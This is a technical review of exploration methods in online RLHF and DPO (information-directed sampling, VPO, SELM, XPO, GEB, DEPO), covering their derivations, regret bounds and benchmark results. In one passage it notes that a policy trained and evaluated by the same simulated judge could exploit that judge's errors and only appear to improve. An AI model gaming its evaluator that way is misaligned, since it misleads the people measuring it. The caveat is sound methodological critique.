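The small positive constant ε, which the paper calls an affirmative nudge, keeps online training from collapsing. Without it, training improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave a worse final policy. If p is 0.8, the better response has a signal of +0.3 and the worse one −0.3 without the constant. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, the signals are +0.35 and −0.25, so the pair as a whole becomes more likely.

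Asghari and colleagues support the constant with training curves but don't derive it. Adding a constant doesn't change the average update when responses are ordinary samples from the current policy, because ∇log π averages to zero over them. But many of the responses in these updates are not ordinary samples, since a rule picked them for their scores or variance. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that when responses come from a different distribution, adding a constant amounts to adding some supervised fine-tuning on them. This keeps the policy close to responses in its data, which may be why the constant works here.

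With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed version matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000, but the setting was favourable. The learner assumes the Bradley-Terry model and the simulated judge follows it exactly, whereas real preferences can form cycles or vary between groups of people. The same judge also provides both the training labels and the final evaluation, so a policy that exploited its errors would appear to have improved. Basing the judge on a much larger model than the learner makes the task harder and more realistic, but doesn't solve either problem.

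Other researchers can't easily check the result, because the paper states that it is not meant to give enough detail to reproduce it, and the prompts come from an internal collection.

### Where the 1,000-fold figure comes from

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion with offline training. They did not run either experiment. They fitted the formula

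w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of each method, where n is the number of labels. The win rate is 50% when n equals a, and b determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. At b = 0.1, for example, ten times as many labels reduce the losses by about a fifth.

The projected gain comes from setting the two fitted curves equal. If b₁ is the exponent of the information-directed method and b₀ is that of offline training, the number of offline labels needed to match n information-directed labels grows like n^(b₁/b₀), so the gain in efficiency grows like n^(b₁/b₀ − 1). A gain of about 10 times at 20,000 labels and 1,000 times at a million implies that b₁ is roughly 2.2 times b₀.

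The projection is sensitive to that ratio. If it were 1.8, with the same tenfold gain at 20,000 labels, the gain at a million would be about 230-fold. The projection also depends on the offline curve continuing to a billion labels, 5,000 times the 200,000 that the training prompts allowed.

The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%, so the 1,000-fold saving is a guess, unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured. In the 2024 experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues, every method's win rate appeared to level off, which they attributed to the limited capacity of the reward model. The starting model may also answer some prompts as well as any model could, which would cap the win rate below 100%. If the information-directed method levelled off soon after 200,000 labels, the gain at a million labels could be much smaller. If offline training levelled off first, no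 number of offline labels would match the information-directed method, and the ratio would be undefined.

### How much comes from choosing the pairs

The tenfold reduction in labels should not all be credited to exploration, because the full method differs from offline training in several ways: it samples from an improving policy, updates both models continually, adds the constant ε and chooses its pairs. According to The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the study, periodic and plain online training helped but did not match the full method. The difference between the offline and online curves is the gain from online updating, and the difference between the online and information-directed curves is the further gain from choosing pairs. Asghari and colleagues plot these curves but state a ratio of labels only for the full method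 against offline training.

Studies that start from a passive online baseline give a better idea of the gain from choosing which pairs to compare. Liu and colleagues' two- to fivefold saving is one estimate. For another, in *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several methods. Online DPO scored 40.5% on AlpacaEval 2 after 38,400 labels, and SEA scored 40.6% after 9,300, about a quarter as many. These results come from a single run. SEA also trains on labels from its own ensemble, so even here the choice of pairs doesn't account for the whole saving. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues found that active selection helped without these extra labels and that adding them helped further.

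AERO, Singhal and colleagues' method, also chooses which prompts the judge labels. If the ensemble members have different favourites among the candidates, the judge labels a pair. If they mostly share a favourite, the ensemble labels a pair itself. AERO also excludes pairs that the members, on average, predict to be close contests, and its threshold would exclude A and B in the example. AERO reached 40.6% after 6,600 labels. In a test on a 1-billion-parameter model, sending the same share of prompts to the judge at random worked less well, so selecting prompts by disagreement was useful. Excluding close contests made only a small difference, but the judge in these experiments was deterministic, so there was no random variation to filter out.

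Choosing pairs by reward uncertainty does not always beat choosing them at random. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models write candidate responses, used an ensemble to choose one pair per prompt, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting dataset with DPO. Random pairs raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.046, compared with 0.023 for double Thompson sampling and 0.016 for infomax. The best of their own rules raised it by 0.127. It picks the top response under one draw from the ensemble and the bottom response under another, which produces pairs with a large gap in quality.

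Infomax did much better when the goal was a good reward model. It improved the reward benchmark by 0.297, against 0.278 for random pairs, a difference just below what Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. This may explain why their findings differ from those of the DeepMind study. In DPO, the policy learns from the same pair that the judge labels, so a pair that is informative to label can still be a poor training example. Asghari and colleagues use infomax to choose what the judge sees, but their policy also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, whose scores are far apart. Neither study tests this explanation directly, but it is a reason not to copy the selection rule without the rest of the method.

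Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that their selection rule gave no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs in online DPO, with models of up to 7 billion parameters and several judges. The rule did prevent some severe losses of general ability in the weakest model, Gemma-2B, but it made each round of labelling and updating take about 20 times as long. It used no ensemble. It chose prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, then pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Neither quantity measures epistemic uncertainty, so the result counts more against using the policy's own confidence as a low-compute substitute for reward ensembles than against the ensembles themselves.

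The value of selection also depends on how much labels cost relative to computation. By 20,000 labels, the DeepMind method has sampled about 640,000 responses, including those to prompts it never sends to the judge. The offline run samples 400,000 for its 200,000 labelled pairs, and more while it trains the policy. Saving 180,000 human labels easily justifies this much sampling, but if an automated judge is cheap, a developer might do as well by labelling more random pairs.

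## Adding an exploration term to direct preference optimization

Choosing pairs by reward uncertainty takes an ensemble, extra candidate responses and a separate reward model. Three algorithms from May 2024 need none of these and instead add a single term to the DPO loss. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proposed VPO, *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed SELM, and Xie and colleagues proposed XPO. The three groups independently arrived at nearly the same term, which lowers the log-probability of responses that another policy, usually the reference policy, tends to give. A short derivation shows why this counts as optimism.

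### From an optimistic reward to a term in the loss

Start with an ordinary reward model. Its loss on the comparisons collected so far is

ℓ(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)).

With little data, many reward functions fit about equally well. An optimistic learner prefers the one under which it could do best. Let J⋆(r) be the highest value of the KL-penalized objective that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. VPO starts from the problem

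minimize ℓ(r) − α·J⋆(r),

where α sets the strength of the optimism. A reward function that promises a lot on untested responses now wins, as long as it doesn't fit the comparisons much worse. The policy then goes after the promised reward. Either it gets it, or the new comparisons contradict the reward function and the learner drops it. Cen and colleagues took the idea from work on adaptive control that goes back to 1982. Unlike the bonus in KL-UCB, it needs no uncertainty estimate for individual responses.

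As written, though, the problem has no minimum. Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 100 to every score leaves ℓ unchanged and raises J⋆ by 100, so the objective can be lowered without limit while the differences between responses' scores stay the same. Cen and colleagues prevent this by *calibration*, allowing only reward functions whose mean is zero over the prompts and over responses from a fixed calibration policy, π_cal. J⋆ then measures how far the best policy's expected reward, minus the KL penalty, exceeds the mean reward of responses from π_cal. Zhang and colleagues get the same effect by subtracting the reference policy's mean reward inside the bonus, so any constant cancels.

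The closed-form solution does the rest. If π_r is the best policy for r, its value on prompt x is β log Z(x), and the formula that DPO uses for the reward rearranges to

β log Z(x) = r(x,y) − β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The left side doesn't depend on y, so the right side is the same for every response, and its average is the same whichever policy supplies the responses. Take them from π_cal, where the mean reward is zero:

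J⋆(r) = −β · E[log π_r(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π_cal.

The reward has dropped out. Writing the reward in ℓ as the policy's implicit reward turns ℓ into the DPO loss, and the π_ref part of the bonus is a constant. What remains is

L(π) = L_DPO(π) + αβ · E[log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π_cal.

(Flipping the sign of the new term gives a cautious version for fixed datasets.)

In the three-response example from the first section, let π_cal be the reference policy and β = 0.5. The best achievable value is β log Z = 1.06, and the reference policy's mean reward is 0.5. Subtracting the mean to calibrate the rewards gives J⋆ = 0.56. We can also compute J⋆ from the policy alone. Its implicit rewards are −1.06, −0.06 and 0.94, and their average, weighted by the reference probabilities, is −0.56, the negative of J⋆.

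Suppose the data contain only comparisons of A with B. The DPO loss doesn't depend on the probability of C, but the new term does. The average of log π over reference responses is −1.32 if C keeps its reference probability of 0.10, and −2.01 if that probability rises to 0.66. Training therefore favors the policy with the lower average, which tries C more often.

The average also falls when C becomes rarer, to −1.47 at a probability of 0.01, and has no lower limit as that probability approaches zero. A cap on how far probabilities can move from the reference policy prevents the learner from exploiting this. If no probability may change by more than a factor of ten, the average is lowest when C has a probability of 0.72.

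### How the three algorithms differ

SELM's loss is VPO's loss with π_cal set to the reference policy. XPO's loss uses the reference responses collected so far instead of an average over all possible ones. The methods differ more in which policy generates each of the two responses and in what the theory guarantees.

| | VPO | SELM | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses whose log-probability the term lowers | from a calibration policy | from the reference policy | reference responses collected so far |
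| Who writes the pair, in the analysed version | current policy writes both | current policy and reference policy | current policy and reference policy |
| Exponential factor in the guarantee | exp(2C + C/β), with rewards between −C and C | exp(B), with log(π/π_ref) between −B and B | exp(2R), with rewards between 0 and R |
| Who writes the pair, in experiments | current policy writes both, or one to rank against two from the dataset | current policy writes one to rank against two from the dataset | current policy writes both |
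| Where the term applies, in experiments | rejected responses | newly sampled responses | both responses in each pair |

VPO's theorem assumes that the reward is linear in d known features of the response. VPO's regret over T rounds is then at most of order exp(2C + C/β)·√(κdT), where κ is the largest ratio of π_cal to π_ref. This bound grows exponentially in 1/β. With C = 1, β = 0.1, a single feature and π_cal equal to π_ref, it falls below T only after about 26 billion rounds, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

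The factor arises in the proof because VPO needs an estimate of how much better its own responses are than those of π_cal, but each comparison in its data is between two responses from the current policy. After training, that policy may produce typical π_cal responses exp(2C/β) times less often than the reference policy does, so the data can contain very little information about them.

Zhang and colleagues analyse a version of SELM that replaces one of the two responses with a reference response. For a class of N policies, they prove regret of order exp(B)·√(d·T·log N), where d now measures the complexity of the class and B bounds the log ratio itself. They credit the proof technique to Xie and colleagues. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy's log ratio can be as large as 1/β, so this guarantee can also become exponential in 1/β.

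### XPO line by line

XPO has the strongest guarantee of the three. The algorithm is as follows:

1. Set the first policy π₁ to π_ref, with an empty dataset.
2. In round t, draw a prompt x_t, one response y_t from the current policy π_t, and one response ỹ_t from π_ref.
3. Ask the judge which is better, and add the labelled pair to the dataset.
4. Choose as π_{t+1} the policy that minimizes α·Σ log π(ỹ_i|x_i) + L_DPO(π), where the sum covers all reference responses so far and L_DPO covers all comparisons so far.
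5. After T rounds, return whichever of the policies has the highest J, as estimated on validation data.

Here α corresponds to αβ in VPO. Adding the new term to existing online DPO code takes one extra line. The guarantee also holds if another fixed policy replaces π_ref in the second step, or if the algorithm collects large batches over fewer rounds.

XPO solves the two-response example that stalls online DPO. At β = 0.02, the first pair almost certainly contains the mediocre response twice, so the DPO loss is the same for both candidate policies. The exploration term breaks the tie because the log-probability of the mediocre response is −0.002 under the reference policy and about −19 under the optimal one. XPO therefore switches to the optimal policy in the second round for any positive α. This case is easy because the learner's only alternative to the reference policy is the optimal one.

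### DPO as value-function approximation

Xie and colleagues reach their loss by following a response token by token. Let s be the prompt and the tokens so far, and a the next token. A *value function* f(s,a) estimates the total reward, less the KL penalty, that the response will earn from that point if it continues with a. Each value function defines a policy:

π_f(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp((f(s,a) − V_f(s))/β), where V_f(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s)·exp(f(s,a)/β).

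V_f(s) is the value that f implies for the text so far. The estimates are consistent if f(s,a) equals the reward for that token plus V_f of the text that now includes it. Any difference between the two is a *Bellman error*. Now add up β log(π_f/π_ref) over all the tokens of a response. Each intermediate V_f appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

β log(π_f(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x,y) − V_f(x) + (the sum of Bellman errors along y).

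The implicit reward is therefore the true reward, shifted by a constant for each prompt and distorted by Bellman errors. When DPO fits the implicit rewards to comparisons, it reduces those errors without computing f. The paper's name for this is implicit Q⋆-approximation, where Q⋆ is the value function of the optimal policy. When f = Q⋆, the errors are zero, V_f(x) equals β log Z(x), and the equation becomes the one that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO.

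The cancellation, like DPO's closed form, fails when the environment responds at random. In deterministic environments, Xie and colleagues' theorem covers multi-step tasks whose rules the learner doesn't know in advance, a broader class than text generation.

### The regret decomposition and the bound

The proof splits a policy's shortfall into a part that optimism controls and a part that data control. Let e(y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y) be the gap between the policy's implicit reward and the true reward. Then for any policy π,

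J(π⋆) − J(π) = β·E_ref[log π(y|x) − log π⋆(y|x)] + E_π[e(y)] − E_ref[e(y)],

where E_ref averages over reference responses and E_π over the policy's own.

The first term is the true optimal value minus the optimal value under the policy's implicit rewards. It is positive only when the implicit rewards underestimate the optimal value, and XPO's exploration term reduces it directly by lowering log π on reference responses. The other two terms give the error in predicting how much better the policy's responses are than the reference policy's. XPO pairs one response from each policy, so its comparisons measure this difference.

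In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the untrained policy falls short of the optimum by 1.06 − 0.5 = 0.56. Its implicit rewards are all zero, so the two error terms cancel and the whole shortfall is in the first term. The untrained policy is the same as the reference policy, so its implicit rewards correctly predict no improvement over it.

The decomposition requires accuracy on the current policy's responses, but the responses in the dataset were generated by earlier policies. Coverability addresses this difference. If the policies in the class overlap enough, new policies can produce very unfamiliar responses only a limited number of times, so accuracy on old responses eventually carries over to new ones.

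The theorem assumes that preferences follow Bradley-Terry with total reward between 0 and R, that the class Π contains the optimal policy, and that |log(π/π_ref)| is at most V/β for every policy in Π and every response. With a suitable α, the returned policy then falls short of the optimum, with probability at least 1 − δ, by at most of order

(V + R) · exp(2R) · √( C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · (log T)² / T ).

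XPO needs about C_cov·log|Π|/ε² comparisons to come within ε of the optimum, ignoring logarithms of T and the factors in V and R. This bound improves on passive exploration by avoiding a factor of exp(1/β), but it is still exponential in the range of the rewards.

The bound is more useful for showing how XPO scales than for estimating how many labels it needs. In the two-response example, with V = R = 1, δ = 0.05 and the unstated constant set to 1, it guarantees a shortfall below 1/8 only after about 240 million rounds. In the worst case, online DPO stalls for longer than that only when β is below about 0.006. The prescribed α also depends on C_cov, which nobody knows for a language model, so developers have to find α by trial and error.

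### A loss that is hard to minimize

The theorem also assumes that step 4 finds the best policy in the whole class. For log-linear policies, the DPO loss is convex, so gradient descent can reach its minimum. The exploration term is not convex, and Xie and colleagues expect the combined problem to get harder as β approaches zero, where exploration matters most. But their loss is differentiable, so developers can still train on it with gradient descent, whereas earlier optimistic methods of similar generality had no workable implementation.

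In the two-response example, XPO moves directly to the optimal policy because it compares complete policies, but gradient descent would start at the reference policy, where the mediocre response already has a probability of 0.998. A small decrease in that response's score lowers its log-probability by only 0.002 times as much, so the exploration term's gradient is almost zero there. More generally, the reference policy maximizes the average of log π over its own responses, so the term's expected gradient is exactly zero at the start of training. The term can strengthen a shift away from the reference policy once the comparisons have begun it, but does little to start one.

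Zhang and colleagues derive the gradient at other points. In each update, the term lowers the probability of a sampled response y with weight π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), which equals exp(−r̂/β), where r̂ is the implicit reward. It pushes down hardest on responses whose implicit reward is already low, and the probability they lose goes to the others.

### The 2024 experiments

All three groups fine-tuned language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters over a few iterations, using an automatic judge, and compared the results with iterative DPO. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after three iterations. These are length-controlled, which corrects for the grader's bias toward long answers.

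| Method and starting model | Starting model | Iterative DPO | With exploration term | Difference from iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELM, Zephyr-7B-SFT | 8.01 | 22.19 | 24.25 | +2.06 |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92 | 33.17 | 34.67 | +1.50 |
| VPO, Zephyr-7B-SFT | 8.01 | 22.19 | 22.15 | −0.04 |
| XPO, Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | 9.08 | 27.33 | 29.35 | +2.02 |

SELM's headline gains over the starting models are 16.24 points for Zephyr and 11.75 for Llama. Iterative DPO alone accounts for 14.18 and 10.25 of those points, so the exploration term contributed at most about an eighth of each gain.

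Zhang and colleagues used about 61,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and a judge with only 0.4 billion parameters. For each prompt, the judge ranked one new response against the two already in the dataset, and the model trained on the best and worst of the three. They replaced the reference policy with the latest policy after every iteration, so the penalty limited how far the model moved in each iteration, not its total distance from the starting model. They also gave Zephyr a round of ordinary DPO first.

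The iterative DPO baseline is strong because it was tuned by grid search and its settings were reused for SELM. In direct comparisons starting from Zephyr, SELM beat iterative DPO even when iterative DPO had twice the data. But SELM was no better than iterative DPO after the first two Zephyr iterations, and with Llama its lead over the best DPO iteration shrank to 0.76 points. The Llama runs also used α = 0.0001, a value at which SELM behaved much like iterative DPO in tests on Zephyr.

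XPO's experiments used 20,000 prompts per iteration, with two responses to each, for about 60,000 labels in total. XPO scored 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 24.9 for iterative DPO, and 76.0 on the GSM8K mathematics test, compared with 72.9. It scored 0.3 to 2.1 points lower on four other reasoning and knowledge tests. Xie and colleagues caution that changing the random seed can move the chat win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than XPO's gain on either chat benchmark.

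They also note that XPO performed comparably to an earlier model trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, four times as many as XPO used. XPO scored lower than that model on AlpacaEval 2 (29.4 against 31.7) and higher on Arena-Hard (27.2 against 23.1). However, their iterative DPO baseline also beat the earlier model on Arena-Hard with two responses per prompt, so exploration can't be the main reason that fewer responses were enough on that benchmark.

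The XPO experiments used a different version of the algorithm from the one the paper analyses. The current policy generated both responses in each pair, although the paper warns that this can prevent exploration when β is small, and the exploration term applied to both. The term's weight was 0.00001 in the first iteration, half that in the second and zero in the third. With β = 0.1, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to each response's log-probability initially has a magnitude of 0.05, which is 5,000 times that of the exploration term in the first iteration. The two become equal only when the policy's implied probability that the losing response would win falls to 0.01%. The third iteration used the ordinary DPO loss, so any benefit from the exploration term there must have come through the earlier models and the data they collected.

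VPO's iterative test followed SELM's setup and took its DPO results from the SELM paper. VPO reached 22.53 after one iteration, about what DPO reached after three, and then stayed level. This could mean that VPO learns faster, but Cen and colleagues report results for the better of two ways of ranking responses, which favours VPO. They also tested VPO on summarization, with a small PaLM 2 model as the policy and a larger one as the judge. Over 5,000 training steps, VPO's win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than that of online DPO but ended higher. In direct comparisons with online DPO, VPO did better with the larger of two values of α. The summarization test is their paper's most direct evidence for the exploration term, because the baseline also collected its data online.

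Their simulations are less informative because they set β to 1 in the first and 5 in the second, which leaves little to discover, as in the simulations of greedy sampling. With β at 1 and ten possible responses, VPO had slightly higher regret than a learner without the bonus for the first 100 rounds and lower regret later.

Later papers treat the three algorithms as baselines to improve on. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that VPO can explore inefficiently. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) compares all three under one setup and argues that their shared formulation can fail to be optimistic. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces this kind of bonus with one computed from the comparisons already collected.

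## Does the exploration term favour untried responses?

The exploration term rewards a policy whose implicit reward is high, but this doesn't necessarily make training give more probability to responses that no judge has seen. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li argue that exploration terms built by the standard recipe fail to favour such responses. Their proof depends on an arbitrary choice of constant and doesn't cover the losses that VPO, SELM and XPO use, but the gradients of those losses show a related weakness.

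### The objection

Li and colleagues define optimism through a derivative. Let π_s be the mixture of policies that produced the data so far, which in practice they replace with π_ref. A bonus is optimistic if

∂/∂π_s(y|x) [ ∂bonus/∂π(y|x) ] < 0.

The inner derivative measures how strongly the bonus pushes up the probability of y. The condition requires this push to be stronger when past policies produced y less often.

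They apply this condition to the recipe from the previous section, which subtracts a multiple of J⋆(r) from the reward model's loss. For one prompt, J⋆(r) is β log E_ref[exp(r/β)]. Their Lemma 3.1 replaces r with the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref), and the bonus becomes

β log E_ref[π/π_ref] = β log 1 = 0.

According to the lemma, training with the bonus gives the same set of optimal policies as training without it. The same substitution with other penalties gives the bonuses below, with constants omitted.

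| Penalty | Bonus after substitution | Where the bonus is largest |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), the usual penalty | constant | same everywhere |
| Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π) | E_ref[log(π/π_ref)] | at π = π_ref |
| Hellinger distance | E_ref[√(π/π_ref)] | at π = π_ref |

The last two reward the policy for staying close to the reference policy, which is the opposite of exploration. Li and colleagues extend this result to a wider class of penalties.

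### Why the lemma misses the losses in use

The algebra is correct, but the result depends on a constant that comparisons do not determine. The implicit reward uses the constant that makes Z(x) = 1, so its J⋆ is zero for every policy.

VPO (Cen and colleagues) and SELM (Zhang and colleagues) instead measure rewards relative to the mean reward under a baseline policy. If that baseline is the reference policy, both bonuses equal β·KL(π_ref ‖ π), which does change with the policy.

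The same repair works for the other penalties. If the reference policy's mean reward is zero, its value is also zero, because its penalty is zero. J⋆ is then at least zero, and equals zero only when the reference policy is already optimal. For forward KL the bonus becomes β·E_ref[π_ref/π + log(π/π_ref) − 1], which is zero at the reference policy and positive everywhere else. So the pull towards the reference policy comes from the choice of constant, not from the divergence.

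Li and colleagues concede in an appendix that the three algorithms' losses differ from the loss in their lemma and remain effective. They treat these losses as special cases of their own corrected bonus. They also object that VPO's experiments replace the calibration policy with rejected responses. This objection is fair, because VPO's theory requires a fixed calibration policy and the rejected responses come from a policy that keeps changing.

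### What the term does to a rare response

Meeting the optimism condition doesn't settle what training will do. The condition treats each probability as if it could move on its own, but probabilities must sum to one. In a softmax policy, each response has a logit z, and its probability is proportional to exp(z). The derivative of E_ref[log π] with respect to a response's logit is π_ref(y) − π(y). A gradient step that lowers this average therefore moves each logit in proportion to

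π(y) − π_ref(y).

This is why the term does nothing at the start of training and afterwards amplifies whatever departures the data have begun.

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the judge has so far compared only A with B. DPO moves the logits of A and B by equal and opposite amounts and leaves C's unchanged. The table shows the policy after the logits of A and B have each shifted by 0.5, and the push that the exploration term then adds.

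| Response | Reference | If B won: probability | Push on logit | If A won: probability | Push on logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.775 | −0.125 | 0.958 | +0.058 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.211 | +0.121 | 0.035 | −0.055 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.014 | +0.004 | 0.006 | −0.004 |

The data contain nothing about C in either case, but with a step size of 0.1, the term would raise C's probability by about 0.8% when B won and lower it by about 0.6% when A won. If the most common response wins, the term adds to its lead.

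The direct push on a response that is rare under both policies is also tiny, because it lies between −π_ref(y) and π(y). In a language model, C may still gain because it resembles B, but that gain comes from how the model generalizes, which the exploration term can only amplify.

Xie and colleagues replace the average over reference responses with a sum over sampled ones, which helps slightly. If ten reference samples for this prompt contain A nine times and B once, C has a frequency of zero. At the start of training, the pushes on A, B and C are 0, −0.01 and +0.01. The term therefore favours the untried response, C, from the first step, but only in proportion to C's current probability.

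XPO's guarantee still holds because it assumes an exact search over complete policies. If the comparisons showed that A and B are equally good, and no probability could change by more than a factor of ten, that search would give C a probability of 0.10, the highest that limit allows.

Zhang and colleagues offer a different reason to expect useful exploration, but it doesn't show that the term favours untried responses. They prove that the term lowers the probability of responses from a policy that favours low implicit reward while staying close to the current policy. That policy's formula simplifies to the reference policy, so the theorem only restates what the term does.

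### Where the probability goes

Applying the term only to rejected responses, as VPO's language-model experiments do, can make matters worse by lowering the probability of untried responses. Suppose B is the rejected response and the policy takes one gradient step of size 1 to lower log π(B). The logits of A, B and C change by +0.90, −0.91 and +0.01. A's probability rises from 0.90 to 0.98, while the probability of C, which nobody has judged, falls by more than half, from 0.010 to 0.0045.

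*MaPPO* (2025) calls the same pattern in DPO the squeezing effect, in which training takes probability away from every response except the one the model is most confident in. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) stresses another pattern. When training makes both the chosen and the rejected response less likely, probability shifts to responses outside the data. Both patterns can occur at once, because the response the model is most confident in may not be in the dataset, but neither implies that rare responses become more likely.

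### The corrected bonus

The General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) adds a term to the reward that depends on the reference policy and offsets the effect of the penalty. The resulting bonus is

β·E_ref[u·f′(u) − f(u)],

where f defines the divergence and u is a positive function that the developer chooses. If u depends only on π, any function that falls as π rises meets the optimism condition, provided it stays large enough. Under the usual KL penalty the bonus is just the average of u, up to a constant. Li and colleagues test three choices, and SELM and XPO correspond to a fourth, u = 1 − log π.

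The softmax calculation is a quick test of all four. The table omits the factor β and shows the push on each logit in the three-response example before any training.

| Quantity that training raises | A (0.90) | B (0.09) | C (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −E_ref[log π], as in SELM and XPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −E_ref[π] | −0.074 | +0.066 | +0.008 |
| E_ref[arctanh(1 − π)] | −0.035 | +0.031 | +0.004 |
| E_ref[1/π] | +1.70 | −0.73 | −0.97 |

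Two of the corrected bonuses encourage exploration from the first step, lowering the probability of the common response and raising the probabilities of both rarer ones. The 1/π version does the reverse, because the easiest way to increase an average of 1/π is to make a rare response even rarer. It still meets the formal condition, but that condition varies the reference probability while holding π fixed, and the two can't vary separately at the start of training, when π equals π_ref.

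These figures describe the bonus as the theory defines it. In a simulation with 1,000 options, where the best option lay in a region the starting policy rarely sampled, training with each of the three corrected bonuses, including 1/π, found it, while DPO settled on a worse one. The language-model experiments, however, compute the bonus only on rejected responses. Li and colleagues justify this by saying that rejected responses lie in low-probability regions. But the bonus lowers the probability of the responses it applies to, so if they were right, it would discourage exploration in those regions.

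### Results against VPO, SELM and XPO

The experiments trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for three iterations on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model as the judge. The table gives win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts, under the usual KL penalty.

| Method | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.42 | 73.11 |
| SELM | 77.56 | 74.19 |
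| XPO | 79.71 | 72.40 |
| VPO | 78.57 | 71.61 |
| GEB, −π | 81.00 | 74.34 |
| GEB, 1/π | 80.00 | 74.76 |
| GEB, arctanh(1 − π) | 79.71 | 74.98 |

In single runs, the best corrected bonus beats the best older one by 1.3 points on Mistral and 0.8 on Llama. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with DPO five times, the standard deviations were around 1 point, so the lead over the older bonuses could be noise. The lead over DPO is better supported. It averaged 2.1 to 3.1 points on Mistral and 1.0 to 1.7 on Llama across those repeats, and five of the six differences were statistically significant. However, Li and colleagues tried several weights for each bonus and reported the best result, which favours the bonuses because plain DPO has no such weight to tune.

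The 1/π version did about as well as the other two, although its initial gradient points in the opposite direction. This suggests that something other than exploration, perhaps the extra pressure on rejected responses, explains part of the gain. In an ablation on Mistral, applying the bonus to all responses gave win rates of 79.6 to 79.8. Applying it only to rejected responses gave higher win rates for two of the three versions and the same win rate for the third.

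The gains were larger in mathematics. Li and colleagues kept 12,000 problems that Qwen2.5-7B failed to solve in two attempts, and trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 samples rose from 57.8% to 64.6–65.8% on OlympiadBench, and from 23.2% to 28.2–29.5% on AIME 2025. Because each pair requires a correct answer, the test measures how well a model learns from rare successes more than how well it finds the first one.

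### A bonus computed from past comparisons

All these terms use the reference policy as a stand-in for what the learner has tried. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, from May 2026, proposes DEPO, which uses the record of comparisons instead. A frozen copy of the model turns each response into a list of 512 numbers, by averaging its last-layer activations and projecting them at random. The difference between two responses' lists is the pair's feature vector ψ. DEPO then computes

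V = λI + Σ ψψᵀ, summed over past pairs, and b = γ·√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ).

The radius b is large when a new pair differs in a direction that past pairs did not. Suppose 99 past pairs differed by one unit in length and none differed in format. With λ = 1, the square root is 0.1 for another pair that differs in length and 1 for a pair that differs in format. In theory, DEPO adds b to the estimated reward difference and rewards the policy when the resulting optimistic estimate of its chance of winning is high.

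The training loss keeps little of this. For each recorded pair it adds a multiple of

σ(β log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)) + b),

where y′ is the second response. Since b doesn't depend on the policy, it affects the gradient only through the slope of σ. DEPO scales b so that a typical pair gets 0.02. When π(y′) equals π_ref(y′), the slope is 0.25 with or without that addition, and even a pair ten times as uncertain changes it by just 1%. The formula as printed also raises the probability of y′, which the learner has already tried, while the theoretical bonus falls as that probability rises. The sign may be a misprint, but correcting it would not make b matter more.

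DEPO's guarantee concerns preference regret, the shortfall in the chance of beating the second response. It assumes that preferences follow Bradley-Terry and that rewards are linear in d known features, with parameters of size at most S. Apart from a term common to both cases, regret is at most of order exp(O(S))·d·√T. If every direction of feature space has variance of at least γ_min in each new comparison, the bound becomes

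exp(O(S))·√d·(√(T/γ_min) + 1/γ_min²).

The second bound improves on the first by logarithmic factors at most, although Zhang, Tang and colleagues present it as an improvement for diverse data. They assume that ψ has length at most 1, so the variances over d directions sum to at most 1 and γ_min can't exceed 1/d. Substituting γ_min = 1/d gives d·√T again, plus an extra term.

DEPO's experimental results are better than this analysis would suggest. After three iterations starting from a Llama-3-8B model, DEPO scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval 2, against 36.1 for DPO, 38.2 for XPO and 40.1 for POPO, the preference-based bonus from *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration*. The win rates on held-out training prompts were closer, at 74.1 for DEPO, 72.5 for DPO, 72.9 for XPO and 73.2 for POPO. In a programming test that ranked answers by how many test cases they passed, DEPO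 solved 62.5% of easy problems and 9.7% of hard ones, while the other methods solved 57.6% to 58.4% and 8.7% to 9.4%.

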